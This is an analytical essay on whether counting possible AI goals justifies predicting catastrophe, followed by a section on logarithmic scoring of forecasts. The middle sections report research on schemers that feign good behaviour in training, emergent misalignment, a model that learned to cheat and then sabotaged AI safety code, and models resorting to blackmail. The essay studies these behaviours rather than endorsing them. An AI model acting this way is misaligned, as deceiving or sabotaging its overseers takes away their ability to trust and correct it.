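|---|---|
| "Everyone dies" and "someone survives" | 50% |
| The number of survivors, from 0 to 8 billion | 1 in 8 billion |
| Each person's life or death, taken separately | 1 in $10^{2.4 \text{ billion}}$ |
| Arrangements of the solar system's matter | Almost 100% |
| Things an AI could try to maximise | Almost 100%, if step 3 is right |

The second row gives "exactly 5,204,118,377 survivors" the same probability as "none". The third treats people's fates as 8 billion separate coin tosses. Both are poor descriptions, because a single cause would affect everybody. An AI that had a reason to kill half of humanity would probably have the same reason to kill the other half.

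Huemer's rule is to spread belief over causes rather than effects. If an AI's goal determines how many people survive, the rule implies spreading belief over possible goals rather than over numbers of survivors. But an AI's goals come from its training data, its training method and the choices of the people who build it, so the same rule implies spreading belief over those causes instead.

Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He told Patel that the right prior would be that of an alien who had watched 10,000 planets train AIs as Earth is doing. Such an alien would know what a given kind of training tends to produce and could make much narrower predictions. Humans' lack of those observations is a good reason to be unsure about the alien's distribution, but it doesn't show that the distribution is spread evenly over all goals.

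An even spread over goals is also hard to define. Any goal that leaves no room for humans, such as filling space with paperclips, becomes harmless if we add the words "but leave the Earth and its people alone". Every fatal goal therefore has a harmless counterpart, so there are at least as many harmless goals as fatal ones.

The natural response is that goals with extra clauses are more complicated and deserve less weight. Suppose each extra bit of description halves a goal's probability, as in Solomonoff's prior. If the clause takes $b$ bits, the harmless goal's share of each pair is

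$$\frac{1}{1+2^b}$$

With a 20-bit clause this is about one in a million, and with a 3-bit clause it is 11%. The length of the clause depends on the language it is written in. "People" takes a very long description in terms of atoms, but may take a short one for an AI that learned from human writing. Yudkowsky could reply that the AI's notion of "people" may differ from ours. He could also reply that nothing puts the clause there, which is a fair point unless training puts it there.

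### Carlsmith's schemers

*Scheming AIs* (2023), by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, applies counting to the narrower question of how likely training is to produce a schemer. A schemer is an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power later for its own purposes.

His "strict" counting argument compares the AIs that would score highly in training. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to score highly, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals give it a reason to perform well during training. More kinds of schemers than non-schemers therefore score highly, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. This explains why good behaviour in training might fail to filter out bad goals, which Yudkowsky's version leaves unexplained.

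Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" version. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we can explain why training would avoid them. He admits that the argument isn't very principled.

Carlsmith's main doubt is that training may work against schemers strongly enough to outweigh their number. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of schemer for every kind of non-schemer. If training is 1,000 times less likely to produce each kind of schemer than each kind of non-schemer, the two outcomes are equally likely. If it is 100,000 times less likely, the chance of a schemer is about 1%. Carlsmith finds goals that would lead to scheming "scarily common", but he also thinks scheming requires several rather specific things to be true at once. For example, the model must care about the distant future, even though its training may have rewarded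 it only for short tasks. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for AIs that pursue goals, understand their situation and are trained with standard methods.

### The parallel argument about memorising

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with an argument of the same form whose conclusion is false. A neural network must compute a fairly specific function to answer correctly on examples it hasn't seen, whereas one that has merely memorised its training examples can do anything on new ones. Memorising networks therefore far outnumber generalising ones, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce a network that memorises.

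They work this out for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ of the assignments get all 992 training problems right, and the share of these that also get at least half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to calculate. Yet networks trained on such problems do learn to add. Wider networks also usually generalise better in practice, although counting would suggest that larger networks should generalise worse because they can represent more functions.

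Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that memorising networks exist by deliberately training some to do well on their training examples and badly on others. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect in training but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%, even though many bad networks lay close to the path it took.

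An outcome isn't more likely just because there are more possible ways for it to happen. In Yudkowsky's argument, humans would survive only a tiny share of the goals an AI could have. That doesn't by itself make survival unlikely, because the addition network learned to add against far longer odds than anyone has proposed for AI goals.

But the new addition problems resemble the old ones, while training can't fully reproduce the situation in which developers worry about scheming, when an AI has the power to resist them. A schemer would also do well on new examples that resemble its training, so the success of neural networks at generalising doesn't rule out schemers. Belrose and Pope partly answer this by citing John Miller and colleagues, who found that training performance predicts test performance well even when the test examples look fairly different, but none of those tests involved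 an AI with a motive to behave differently.

Some readers also objected that researchers spent decades learning how to prevent memorising. It would have been reasonable to expect the problem before those methods existed, and nobody has an equally well-tested method against scheming.

### Weighting the possibilities by what training finds

Defenders of counting can instead count the possible settings of a network's internal numbers, which training adjusts. Many settings produce the same behaviour. Suppose 100 bits describe a network. A rule for addition that takes 20 bits leaves 80 free, so $2^{80}$ settings implement it. A memorised list that takes 50 bits leaves only 50 free. The rule therefore has $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times as many settings as the list, so counting settings rightly favours the network that generalises.

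This makes a form of counting defensible, but the result now depends on which kind of AI has the simpler description. A schemer can have a very simple goal, since almost any will do, while an AI that wants what its developers want needs a complicated one. But a schemer also has to work out that it is in training and decide to pretend to cooperate. Belrose and Pope add that neural networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on subtle evidence that it could now escape. This is a reason to doubt that training easily produces schemers, though people have trained networks to change their behaviour in response to small cues.

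A later post, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, compares the dispute to Bertrand's chords. It argues that "random" means nothing until somebody describes how the selection works, and that counting goals simplifies a complicated mind, which can badly distort the proportions. One reader replied that friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any space unless the forecaster builds in very specific information. The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and answered that almost none of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet such animals have legs because evolution selected for them.

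The count has little effect on the reader's own final estimate. For illustration, the reader gave a random superintelligent network a chance of about 1 in $10^{9999}$ of being friendly, then raised it to around 20% after training on human text and to perhaps 50% after further training. If so, nearly all the disagreement is about training, and someone who had started from 1 in $10^{50}$ could have reached the same estimate.

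Being unsure which space is right also limits how confident the forecast can be. Suppose that humans have no chance of surviving if training picks goals almost at random, and a 50% chance if it usually produces goals close to the intended ones. A forecaster who gives the first account 90% and the second 10% should put the chance of survival at 5%. To put disaster at 99.9%, the forecaster must be 99.8% sure of the first account, and ignorance about how training works can't justify that much certainty.

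### Do AIs have goals to count?

Belrose and Pope's second objection is that there may be no set of possible goals to spread probability over evenly. They think that an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that "goal" is a word people use to summarise the resulting behaviour. Some writers instead treat an AI as an engine for achieving goals, with a separate slot that could hold any goal. A fully general engine is inefficient, because it has to keep information that would help only with goals the AI doesn't have.

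In one thought experiment, a hospital system uses a language model to propose many plans for an operation, and a second program picks the plan it rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Searching through more plans would turn up ones that fool the second program, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It wouldn't make the system blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

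The example shows that a program can contain an explicit objective without plotting to achieve it. It is less reassuring about safety, since the patient still doesn't get the operation. Companies also want AIs that pursue distant objectives through long series of steps, and the more an AI does this, the more useful it is to describe it as having a goal.

### Rockets are rare too

Almost none of the ways to arrange metal and fuel make a working rocket, but rockets reach orbit because engineers design them to. *Counting arguments and AI* finds the same mistake in the creationist argument that a working protein could never arise by chance. That argument relies on the number of possible sequences, which is about $10^{130}$ for a chain of 100 amino acids with 20 kinds to choose from. But evolution keeps the sequences that work and varies them, rather than drawing sequences at random.

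This objection applies to the test for anti-predictions, which requires that no known process favour the narrow outcome. People deliberately direct AI training at that outcome, so Yudkowsky has to argue that training is too weak or too badly aimed to count.

In another 2023 interview, on the Bankless podcast, he conceded that he must be wrong about something, but doubted that his mistakes would make the problem easier. He said that someone building a rocket for the first time will make errors, but that it would be surprising if an error made the rocket go twice as high on half the fuel.

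Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* answers that this confuses an engineer with a critic. An engineer who is wrong about an unspecified part of a rocket should expect it to do worse. But Yudkowsky is more like an outside critic who has given reasons why the rocket will fail. If one of those reasons is mistaken, the rocket is more likely to succeed. Suppose the critic has three independent reasons, each with a 70% chance of being enough to doom the rocket. The probability of failure is 97%, and it falls to 91% if one reason is mistaken.

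Pope could make sense of Yudkowsky's remark only as coming from someone who considered survival almost impossible before looking at any evidence. Losing an argument would then only return that person to predicting near-certain doom. The maximum-entropy argument puts Yudkowsky in that position. If he would predict disaster from ignorance alone, errors in his theories give him no reason for hope, because rejecting the theories leaves him ignorant again. The rocket reply therefore depends on spreading probability evenly over possible goals and can't also be used to defend doing so.

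Pope also doubts that AI resembles rocketry. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a large language model barely harms it, and doubling the model's size usually improves it. Randomly doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tank would probably destroy the rocket. He argues that a method that gives an AI acceptable values 99% of the time would be close to a full solution. Whether it would be depends on how many times the method is used and how bad one failure would be. If developers used it for 100 AIs and the failures were independent, there would be a 63% chance of at least one failure.

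Yudkowsky thinks a failed superintelligence would leave nobody to try again, whereas engineers usually get to build another rocket after one explodes. This is the better reply to the engineering objection because it doesn't rely on counting. It is also a specific claim about how AI will develop. If dangerous goals show up first in systems too weak to do lasting harm, developers can learn from them as rocket engineers learn from explosions.

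### What training has produced so far

Experiments can show whether trained systems end up with goals near the intended ones or scattered across the space of possible goals. In an early example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned the wrong goal, but one very close to the intended goal. Varying the coin's position in even a small share of training levels made the mistake much less common.

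Small changes in training can have broad effects on language models. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. On a larger set that the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. They called this effect "emergent misalignment". It disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

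This result supports Yudkowsky on one point, since nobody had trained the model to be hostile and few people expected it to become so. But the model acted like a villain from human fiction, rather than pursuing a goal drawn at random from all possible goals. Researchers at OpenAI later found a pattern of internal activity, corresponding to a "toxic persona", that largely controlled the effect. They also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. So these models seem to move between characters they learned from human text, some of which are very bad.

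A similar effect can arise when a model learns to cheat. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training fixed its behaviour in conversations but not in some longer tasks. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

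The rewards were the same with and without those instructions, so the rewards alone didn't determine what the model became, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict. But the difference came from a sentence that people could understand and choose, which doesn't fit a process that produces goals unpredictably.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what models prefer by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. More capable models chose more consistently and had more similar preferences. If training gave models random goals, their preferences should have become less similar instead. But the preferences that models converge on may not be the ones developers want. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which its developers surely did not intend. The experiment also made models choose every time, and a model's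 answers may not match how it acts.

Two studies from 2026 give evidence about where models' goals come from and how consistently models pursue them. Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned choices on one measure from 45% to 9%, and some of the effect survived later training. Alexander Hägele and colleagues asked models the same questions repeatedly and separated consistent errors from erratic ones. Errors became more erratic the longer a model reasoned. This makes accidents seem more likely and steady pursuit of a wrong goal seem less likely, at least for the models they tested.

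Together these results count strongly against spreading probability evenly over all possible goals. Training on human text produces systems with recognisably human habits, good and bad, which developers can shift. The results don't show how closely an AI's goals must match the intended ones for it to be safe. Yudkowsky gives the example of a carpentry test. Among people who have never studied for it, high scorers are good carpenters. Once people earn money for high scores, they prepare for the test itself, and some outscore much better carpenters. Similarly, a goal that almost matches the intended one may do no harm in a weak AI but a great deal in a powerful one.

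Pope disputes the evolutionary version of this worry. Evolution shaped the genes that set up human learning, and each person's brain then learned from its own surroundings. People who grow up eating and enjoying ice cream learn to want it, as one would expect of any learner that is rewarded. The ice cream example therefore compares two learners with different training, while the question about AI is how one trained system will behave in a new situation. This weakens the analogy considerably, though an AI that keeps learning after its release would also face new rewards.

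### Starting from past cases

A forecaster could set aside the space of goals and ask how often comparable events have ended in disaster. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected several groups of such events, known as reference classes. These classes gave prior probabilities of human extinction from AGI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages of about 0.03% to 4% depending on the method. The table shows his results for a fifty-year period.

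| Reference class | What he measured | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newly dominant species | Share of other species driven extinct | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.06% | 0.005% |

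The row for inventions uses a relative of Laplace's rule that pretends to have seen half a success and half a failure. After $n$ inventions without an extinction, it gives the next one a probability of

$$\frac{0.5}{n+1}$$

The estimated chance that the next invention is disastrous is 6.25% after 7 harmless inventions and 0.6% after 81, so it depends mostly on how many past inventions the forecaster counts as having posed a threat. The harmless record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be around to record an invention that had killed everyone.

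The top row is closest to Yudkowsky's argument, since it concerns a more intelligent species pursuing its own ends. Its estimates average 6.7% with an arithmetic mean, but only 0.5% with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the largest estimates. An asteroid doesn't plan or compete for resources, so the bottom row leaves out the features of AGI that worry people most.

Freitas-Groff also estimated what share of the resources now available to humans AGI would control. His priors ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%, well above those for extinction. Humans have taken over a large share of the Earth's land while most other species survive, often in much smaller numbers. Spreading probability evenly over possible goals gives little weight to such partial losses, because this approach assumes that the AI pursues its goal to the limit.

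He recommends these numbers as a starting point, which further argument could change substantially. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of disaster would raise the lowest prior from 0.01% to 0.2%, and the highest from 17% to 80%. A forecaster who starts from past cases can therefore still come to expect disaster, but needs evidence about AI to do so.

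## How much credit does an agnostic forecaster earn?

A forecaster who starts from past cases, one who counts possible goals and one with a detailed theory of AI can each claim to be the reasonable one. Comparing their records requires a rule for grading forecasts against results. The logarithmic score grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. An agnostic who gives every outcome equal probability therefore gets the same grade whatever happens.

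### Why the grade is a logarithm

In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky derives the score from a game in which pressing a button makes a light flash red, blue or green. Before each press, a player divides a dollar of play money among the colours. An experimenter then pays the player real money based only on how much they put on the colour that flashed.

Suppose the light is red 60% of the time, and blue and green 20% each. If the experimenter pays out whatever the player bet on the color that comes up, a player who divides the dollar in those proportions earns 44 cents a round on average. A player who puts the whole dollar on red earns 60 cents, so this payment rule rewards players for exaggerating their confidence.

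Under a *proper* scoring rule, players do best on average by reporting exactly what they believe. Several rules have this property, including one based on squared error. Yudkowsky adds the requirement that two presses give the same total whether the experimenter grades them separately or as one combined forecast. Suppose a player gives green 60% on the first press and, after seeing green, gives blue 25% on the second. The combined forecast for "green, then blue" is 60% × 25%, or 15%. The probabilities multiply but the scores have to add, so the score must be a logarithm:

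$$S = \log_2 p$$

Here $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The two presses score −0.74 and −2 bits, and the combined forecast scores −2.74. A forecaster who was certain of the right answer scores 0, and everyone else scores below 0.

The score rewards honesty. For example, a forecaster who believes there is a 60% chance of rain expects to score −0.97 bits by saying 60%, −1 by saying 50% and −1.12 by saying 80%. In general, someone who believes the distribution $p$ but reports $q$ expects to score $D(p \,\|\, q)$ bits less than by reporting $p$. This is the relative entropy from the discussion of base measures, and it is zero only when the report matches the belief.

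The logarithmic score has two other properties that suit disputes about agnostic forecasts. According to *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020), it is the only strictly proper rule that is "local", meaning that the grade depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, not on how they divided the rest. The paper also shows that a smooth change of variable never alters which forecast gets the better logarithmic score, while it can reverse the ranking under some other proper rules.

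The cube factory illustrates the second property. If the next cube has a side of 0.5 cm, the forecaster who spread belief evenly over side length outscores the one who spread it evenly over volume by 2.4 bits, whether the judge measures the side or the volume. The score can't help anyone choose a prior before seeing a cube, but afterwards the two forecasters can agree on which of them did better.

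Rare events are another reason to use logarithmic scores. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their squared errors are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores differ by 3.3 bits. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because one of its main goals is to forecast consequential events like this.

### Calibration and telling cases apart

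*Proper Scoring Rules* calls a forecast calibrated when the events it gives a particular probability happen that often. Someone who often says "98%" should be wrong about two times in a hundred. Yudkowsky points out that being wrong only five times in a thousand is also poor calibration, because they should have said 99.5%.

Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster who says "90%" on a quarter of mornings and "10%" on the rest would also be perfectly calibrated if it rained on 90% of the first group of days and 10% of the second. Only the second forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones, and therefore earns a better logarithmic score, averaging −0.47 bits a day compared with −0.88 for the first. Over a year, the difference adds up to about 150 bits.

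For an agnostic, calibration can even be automatic. If a forecaster lists ten outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and gives each a 10% chance, one in ten of those forecasts will always come true. The same is true of the man who gave even odds on the lottery. He put 50% on "I win" and 50% on "I don't win", and exactly one of the two comes true every week. But his forecasts of winning are badly miscalibrated when checked on their own. So an agnostic can't cite calibration over a complete list of outcomes as evidence that the list was sensible.

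Two forecasts can also have the same probability now but respond very differently to evidence. *Disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms* uses "resilience" for how little a forecaster expects an estimate to change. Its examples are a fair coin and the 100th toss of a biased one. If nobody knows which way the biased coin leans, both forecasts start at 50%. Seeing the first 99 tosses should change the forecast for the biased coin a lot, but not the one for the fair coin. A forecaster who claims ignorance about AI is in the same position as someone forecasting the biased coin, and loses points by treating 50% as settled.

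### A theorist against an agnostic

Suppose a question has ten possible outcomes. The agnostic gives each of them 10%. A theorist gives one outcome 70% and divides the remaining 30% among the other nine, so each gets 3.3%. If the theorist's favourite happens, the theorist beats the agnostic by

$$\log_2 \frac{0.70}{0.10} = \log_2 7 \approx 2.8 \text{ bits}$$

If the theorist's prediction comes true, the likelihood ratio favors the theorist 7 to 1, and the theorist beats the agnostic by $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits. If anything else happens, the ratio favors the agnostic 3 to 1, and the theorist loses by $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. If the theorist is right a fraction $r$ of the time, the average advantage is $2.81r - 1.58(1-r)$ bits, which is positive when $r$ is above 36%.

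The theorist can therefore be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time and still outscore the agnostic. Over ten such questions, the theorist leads by 6.1 bits, or odds of about 69 to 1, after getting five right. If the theorist gets only three right, the agnostic leads by about 6 to 1.

The required accuracy rises with the theorist's confidence:

| Probability on the favourite | Gain if right (bits) | Loss if wrong (bits) | Accuracy needed to beat the agnostic |
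|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 19% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 0.8 | 27% |
| 70% | 2.8 | 1.6 | 36% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 50% |
| 99% | 3.3 | 6.5 | 66% |

Beating the agnostic is a lower standard than being honest about one's accuracy. A theorist who says 70% but is right 36% of the time roughly ties with the agnostic, and would have scored about 0.35 bits more per question by saying 36%.

Some theorists do worse than the agnostic because there is no pattern to find. In a 1966 experiment by Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards, which Yudkowsky describes, people guessed the colours of cards in a random sequence that was 70% blue. Many kept looking for a pattern, and even those paid for each correct guess said "blue" only about 76% of the time. Guessing blue on 70% of the cards and red on the rest is right only 58% of the time, compared with 70% for always guessing blue. If a pattern-seeker who was right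 58% of the time had announced each guess with 90% confidence, they would have scored an average of 0.6 bits per card worse than someone who said "70% blue" every time.

According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site's Baseline score rescales the logarithmic score so that an agnostic who gives all outcomes equal probability earns 0, and a perfect forecast on a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question earns 100. Metaculus calls this flat prior "pretty easy to beat". That is fair for questions where news, statistics and other people's forecasts are available, but it doesn't show that anyone can beat the flat prior on a question where none of these exists.

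### Combining the theories

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the theorist and the agnostic. Give each theory $i$ a starting weight $w_i$, with the weights summing to 1, and let $P_i$ be the probability that the theory gave to everything that has happened. The mixture gives these events the probability $\sum_i w_i P_i$. None of the terms in this sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as any one of them:

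$$P_{\text{mix}} \geq w_k P_k \quad \text{and so} \quad \log_2 P_{\text{mix}} \geq \log_2 P_k - \log_2 \frac{1}{w_k}$$

The mixture's total score is therefore never more than $\log_2(1/w_k)$ bits behind theory $k$'s, however many questions they answer. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) derives this bound for Bayesian mixtures. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) gives a more general version, which it credits to a 2006 book by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, and notes that this version holds whatever the experts predict and whatever happens. If the theories have equal weight, the mixture ends at most 3 bits behind the best of eight theories, or 10 bits behind the best of a thousand.

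The mixture has to shift its weights by Bayes' rule as results come in. Suppose a forecaster gives the theorist and the agnostic equal weight, and the theorist is right ten times in a row. The updated mixture finishes 1 bit behind the theorist. A forecaster who resets to equal weights before every question keeps giving the theorist's favourite 40% and finishes 8 bits behind. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* shows that the upper limit on the loss from resetting the weights grows with the number of questions.

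The bound also implies that a theorist can limit the loss from a wrong theory by mixing in the agnostic forecast. Giving the agnostic forecast 10% of the weight worsens the score by at most 0.15 bits compared with using the theory alone, and keeps the theorist from falling more than 3.3 bits behind the agnostic. Without it, a theorist who gives an outcome zero probability gets an infinitely bad score if that outcome happens.

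This argument for humility is strong when there are many questions to answer, but weaker for a single unprecedented event. Suppose the theory that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe starts with a weight of 1% and makes the same predictions as the other theories about everything that happens beforehand. Its weight will still be 1% on the day before the catastrophe. The bound limits the mixture's extra log loss to 6.6 bits, which is small over a thousand questions, but that limit helps little if this was the question that mattered. The bound also doesn't cover theories left out of the mixture.

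### Ignorance about details as confidence about the whole

Suppose a forecaster considers 1,000 outcomes equally likely, and 10 of them are good. This forecaster gives a 99% chance of a bad outcome. A second forecaster gives a 50% chance of a good outcome and a 50% chance of a bad one, and divides each 50% equally among the outcomes of that kind.

Because logarithmic scores add, we can separate each forecaster's score on the broad question from the score on the details:

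| What happens | Part of the forecast | Equal weight on 1,000 outcomes (bits) | Even odds of good and bad (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad outcome | Good or bad? | −0.01 | −1 |
| | Which bad outcome? | −9.95 | −9.95 |
| A good outcome | Good or bad? | −6.64 | −1 |
| | Which good outcome? | −3.32 | −3.32 |

The forecasters always tie on the details, since neither claims to know them. On the broad question, the forecaster who counted 1,000 outcomes gains about 1 bit if the outcome is bad and loses 5.6 bits if it is good. This forecaster comes out ahead on average only if more than 85% of such cases end badly.

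Yudkowsky's defence is that he claims no detailed theory. The table shows why this excuses him from saying which of the 990 bad outcomes will happen, but doesn't excuse him if none of them does. Someone who gives a 99% answer to the broad question needs to be right as often as anyone else who says 99%.

The person who gives even odds isn't purely agnostic either. On the list of 1,000 outcomes, that forecast gives each good outcome 5% and each bad one about 0.05%, which makes each good outcome 99 times as likely as each bad one. Metaculus' zero point also depends on how the question is worded. The baseline is 50% for a yes-or-no question about whether the outcome will be good, but 0.1% per outcome for a multiple-choice question listing all 1,000, which makes a bad outcome 99% likely. Because the scoring rule depends on a list of outcomes chosen in advance, it can't be used to decide which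 of these two people is the agnostic.

The alien observer who watches AIs being trained on 10,000 planets would know after a few dozen which forecast was better. On a single planet, a disaster gives the pessimist a lead of 1 bit, a likelihood ratio of only about 2 to 1, and nobody would survive to record it.

### What can a forecast of the end point earn beforehand?

Patel wanted some earlier predictions by which to grade Yudkowsky's forecast before the disaster. He imagined someone with a new theory of economics who predicts that a depression in the next ten years will destroy civilisation. When asked for an earlier prediction, this person replies that many paths are possible but all of them end in collapse.

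Yudkowsky agreed that such predictions would be nice to have, but argued that it is easier to predict an end point than the path to it. He compared his view of AI to natural selection, and contrasted both with gravity. Astronomers used Newton's theory to work out where to look for Neptune before anyone had found it with a telescope. Natural selection explains an animal's organs very well once we know what they are, but nobody could have used it to list them in advance. Yudkowsky added that biologists can sometimes predict the features of a new animal in a familiar niche, because they have already seen what lives in similar ones.

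Patel replied that Darwin's theory was much better developed than any current theory of intelligence. He thought a closer comparison was the Roman poet Lucretius, who had only a hint of the idea of natural selection. Hints, he said, don't support very strong conclusions. Yudkowsky answered that his conclusion wasn't strong. He thought the strong claim was that humans might survive, and that he was only weakening it.

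End points are often easier to predict than paths. If you drop a marble into a bowl, you can say where it will come to rest without knowing how it will roll. But people trust that forecast because they have watched other marbles and because tested laws of motion explain the result. Patel's economist has neither support. Yudkowsky's comparison shows that a good theory may predict little about the path, but natural selection deserves credit because a vast number of facts fit it better than they fit the alternatives. The claim that humans might survive would be the strong one only because of the outcome space, so this last reply assumes the point in dispute.

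Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of catastrophe can earn little credit before the catastrophe happens. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 50% chance within 20 years, at a constant risk each year, and a rival considers it impossible. The forecaster loses 0.05 bits to the rival each year that passes without a catastrophe, or 1 bit over 20 years. If the catastrophe happens, the forecaster wins by an infinite margin, but nobody is left to compare the scores. Yudkowsky similarly argued that, until the world ends, people can always improve their track records by betting money that it won't.

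If the forecaster expects the catastrophe only after someone builds a superintelligence, earlier years without a catastrophe count neither for nor against the forecast. Someone who makes only this prediction has zero credit during those years, and can gain credit only by making other predictions.

### Christiano's demand for differing predictions

Patel suggested that a model in which the world ends and one in which it doesn't should give different predictions about some earlier event. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had pressed Yudkowsky on this in a long discussion in 2021. Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, solar panels and most other technologies, which started small and improved steadily as investment grew. He thought Yudkowsky was treating AI like the atomic bomb, whose effect arrived suddenly. Christiano accepted that AI might be different, but wanted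 Yudkowsky to use this belief to make a prediction they could check before the end.

Yudkowsky thought this was like asking for a forecast of global warming based on its effects in the time of *Homo erectus*. He expected AI to have a modest effect on the world economy until it passed a critical threshold, so economic figures from before the threshold would be much the same on both views.

Yudkowsky also held that AlphaGo's sudden success at Go should have surprised anyone with Christiano's view. Christiano answered that it hadn't surprised him much. He cited a 2014 graph that showed Go programs improving by about one handicap stone a year since 1980, and conceded that the later AlphaZero was probably about ten years ahead of that trend. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked handicap stones in hindsight because they made progress look smooth. Christiano replied that the graph was older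 than AlphaGo, and that Yudkowsky should either name bets on similar events or stop counting AlphaGo as evidence for his own view.

Christiano's demand is reasonable, because we can grade forecasters only on probabilities they stated beforehand. Neither man had given a probability for AlphaGo's success, so each could honestly remember having held a view that allowed for it. They eventually found one question they disagreed on, whether an AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, but their probabilities differed only by a factor of two.

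The same problem affects evidence from current AI systems. In online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases such as a model that resorted to blackmail, models that cheated on programming tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They argue that these cases fit their theory that AIs have "alien drives" much better than the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replies that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all human behaviour, so a theory of "human drives" explains them even better.

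Both comparisons can be correct. Suppose such behaviour had a 50% chance of appearing if AIs have alien drives, 5% if it is easy to make them nice, and 60% if they have human drives. The cases would then favour alien drives over easy niceness by 10 to 1, and human drives over alien ones by 6 to 5. An observation supports a hypothesis only relative to an alternative, and Yudkowsky and Soares chose an alternative that is easy to beat.

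The essay also argues, as other critics have, that the theory is unfalsifiable. Defenders answer that if two camps predict the same events until the end, neither can refute the other. Critics reply that someone who predicts a green sky takes a risk that someone who allows any colour avoids. The logarithmic score is consistent with both points. Two forecasts that give an event the same probability get the same score. But if the sky is green, a forecaster who gave green a 99% probability gains nearly one bit on one who gave it 50%, and could do so only by risking a loss of 5.6 bits if it wasn't.

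*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* also compares friendly AIs to a coworker who brings home-made cookies. The coworker might be planning to poison everybody, and one could argue that most possible motives for sharing cookies aren't generous. But without specific evidence of a plot, nobody should believe in one. The cookies are about equally likely on either theory, so the conclusion depends on the prior. For coworkers, the prior is strongly against poisoning, because people have safely eaten an enormous number of shared cookies. The example shows that friendly behaviour isn't evidence of a plot, but it can't supply a prior for AIs with the power to take over, because there is no such record for them.

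### Probabilities that depend on the framework

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, turned this difficulty into a general argument. It calls a probability canonical if, given the evidence, it stays stable across all reasonable scientific frameworks. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because astronomers agree on the laws of motion and every new observation of an orbit moves their estimates towards the same number. The essay argues that the chance of a catastrophe from AI is non-canonical and mostly reflects the framework a forecaster started with.

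The essay's example contrasts two ways of thinking about superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die without it. Yudkowsky answered with a parable about a cult that welcomes an incoming asteroid in the hope of immortality. The essay uses the two men only as stand-ins for these ways of thinking, and notes that Bostrom's own analysis considers a wide range of probabilities of catastrophe.

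The argument treats each framework as a programming language in which some stories about the future have shorter descriptions than others. As in Solomonoff's prior, every extra bit of description halves a story's probability. Suppose catastrophe takes 10 bits fewer to describe than safety in one language and 10 bits more in the other. A forecaster using the first language then starts with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of catastrophe, and one using the second starts with odds of about 1,000 to 1 against.

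Evidence would normally bring them together, but if both frameworks predict the history of AI so far equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1 and the starting odds barely change. The essay calls this "evidential screening".

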